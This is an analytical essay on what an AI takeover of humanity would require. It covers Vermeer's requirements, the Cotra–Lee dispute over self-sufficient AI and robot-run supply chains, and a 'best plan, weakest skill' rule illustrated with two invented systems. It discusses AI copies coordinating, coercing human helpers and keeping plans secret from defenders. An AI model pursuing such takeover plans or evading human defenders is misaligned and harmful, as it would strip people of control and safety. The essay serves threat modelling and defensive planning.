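Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four requirements were missing, which is a minimum rule. The first isn't a skill, and the second depends partly on which systems people connect to AI, so more copies might not help with either.

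*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control could force people to do what it needed, and would be in no hurry. This makes Vermeer's list a weaker guide to what a takeover requires, because an AI that kept people alive and working wouldn't have to operate without them.

A takeover by many copies would also require them to coordinate, which Karnofsky assumes. In the LessWrong discussion of the Cold Takes post, one commenter asked how AIs run by different companies would come to trust one another. If they could plan together by email, a person could pose as an AI and ask about the plan. Karnofsky considered such questions outside the scope of his post.

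Defenders can look for the copies' weakest skill among those the plan needs, rather than trying to beat them at everything, and a trick that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the rest. How much this matters depends on whether the copies can keep trying unnoticed or one visible mistake would alert the defenders.

### Robots, repairs and power stations

The longest dispute about the list is over physical production. A commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that AIs would gain nothing from defeating humanity unless they first had robots able to replace people, because otherwise the power stations would fail and the AIs would shut down.

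Another commenter answered that the AIs wouldn't need a whole economy straight away. Even if they took 30 years to learn to make chips, they could use existing chips, scrap metal and parts from old machines until then. The first commenter replied that robots would still have to run power stations, drive trucks and build more robots. This would require the equivalent of a city's economy, with at least many thousands of human-shaped robots, though a million would probably be enough.

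Relying on existing chips, without making new ones, would also reduce the raw number of copies. If 5% of the chips failed each year, a million copies would fall to about 215,000 after 30 years.

Knowing how to use the robots is a separate problem. A post from AI Impacts argues that an AI couldn't be confident of rebuilding its own supply chain without testing every part of it, and that killing the people who run the supply chain before doing so would be risky because the AI's skills would be untested. Even perfectly dexterous robots wouldn't remove this problem, since most people have the dexterity they need but still can't make a computer chip.

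Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee take up the same dispute in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Cotra, now at METR, defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems, together with their factories, mines and robots, that could keep increasing their numbers if every human died. She thinks such AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that such AI will never exist.

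Lee expects robots to remain worse than people at handling objects, and too expensive to repair. He also stresses unwritten knowledge, such as the right settings for a particular machine in a chip factory. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She suspects that software limits today's robots more than their bodies do.

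Lee and Cotra are closer on a weaker milestone, in which AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the remaining physical work. Lee thinks this could be possible in theory a decade or more before robots can do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He thinks this arrangement would need far more than a thousand people, perhaps tens of millions, because someone has to be physically present at every mine and telephone pole. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She says that if the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough for a takeover.

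AI that has to outlast humanity must therefore be able to handle physical production itself. In a takeover that leaves people alive, people could do some of that work, and the question is how many would have to cooperate and for how long.

### The best plan and its weakest skill

Both sides can be right about part of the problem. A plan fails if the AI lacks any skill the plan needs, but the AI needs only one plan that works. The rule that follows is to find the weakest required skill in each plan, then take the plan with the best result:

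result = maximum over plans of [minimum over required skills of (AI's level ÷ level the plan requires)]

If the result is at least 1, the AI can carry out at least one plan. Sotala points out that the required capability level depends on the defences. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise predicts that the minimum capabilities needed to undermine human control will rise as oversight and safeguards improve.

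Suppose the jobs in an economy use three skills, A, B and C. Plan 1 needs A and B, Plan 2 needs A and C, and each plan requires a score of at least 1, which is human level, in both of its skills. The table compares two invented systems.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Skill A | 1.4 | 6 |
| Skill B | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Skill C | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.87 (fail) | 2.2 (pass) |
| Weakest skill over all jobs | 0 (fail) | 0.2 (fail) |
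| Plan 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Plan 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Best plan | 1.2 (pass) | 0.4 (fail) |

Judging by the average identifies the wrong system as dangerous, and judging by the minimum over all jobs misses the danger from System X. A million copies of System X count as 870,000 workers under the average, zero under the minimum over all jobs, and 1.2 million under the definition tied to takeover tasks.

The rule also shows which defences would help. If defenders double the level of skill B that Plan 1 requires, System X's result falls from 1.2 to 0.6. Doubling the required level of A lowers it to 0.7, and also makes Plan 2 harder for a later version that has gained skill C. Making C harder has no effect on System X, because its best plan doesn't use C. Toner wants people to push AI for cyberdefence and biodefence now, so that these become some of its strengths.

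Nobody has a complete list of real takeover plans or of the skills each one needs. Leaving out a plan can only make the result too low, and Sotala's unknown combinations of abilities are a reason to think that plans are missing. Lee's unwritten factory knowledge is a reason to think that required skills are missing too, which can only make the result too high. We can't tell from the rule which error is larger.

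### Help from people and software

A missing skill rules out a plan only if nothing else can supply that skill. If people supplied skill C at human level, System Y's result on Plan 2 would rise from 0.4 to 1, and the system would pass.

Persuasion or coercion would then replace C as a required skill, and secrecy would become harder as the number of helpers grew. If each helper who knew about the plan had a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, 100 helpers would keep the secret about 37% of the time, and 1,000 almost never would. This is one reason the number of people Cotra wants to track matters so much. Helpers who don't know about the plan can't report it, though they may still notice something odd.

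Every copy of an AI can use ordinary software without having to persuade anyone. A calculator makes up for poor arithmetic, and a database makes up for some kinds of poor memory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore recommends assessing abilities both individually and as they work together in the deployed system. But software can supply only skills that someone has already automated, and defenders may be able to cut off the AI's access to it.

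### Employment and danger

An AI that can do only 1% of jobs will probably have little effect on total employment, because that effect depends on adding up the work AI can do across many jobs. The danger of a takeover depends on the best available plan, so the same AI could be very dangerous if that 1% covers every skill the plan needs.

An AI can also merit a different score for the same skill in each setting. An employer gives the AI instructions and access, corrects its mistakes and keeps it away from work it does badly, whereas a defender does the opposite. Success rates from cooperative workplaces may therefore overstate what copies could do against opposition.

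Running more copies increases the amount of work done, but it doesn't always increase the danger. Running 2.5 times as many copies of System Y would make up for its score of 0.4 at skill C only if that score means it works slowly.

The same systems can rank differently for the two purposes. In jobs that need only skill A, a million copies of System Y could do the work of six million people, compared with 1.4 million for System X. System Y is therefore the bigger threat to those jobs, but only System X can carry out either plan alone.
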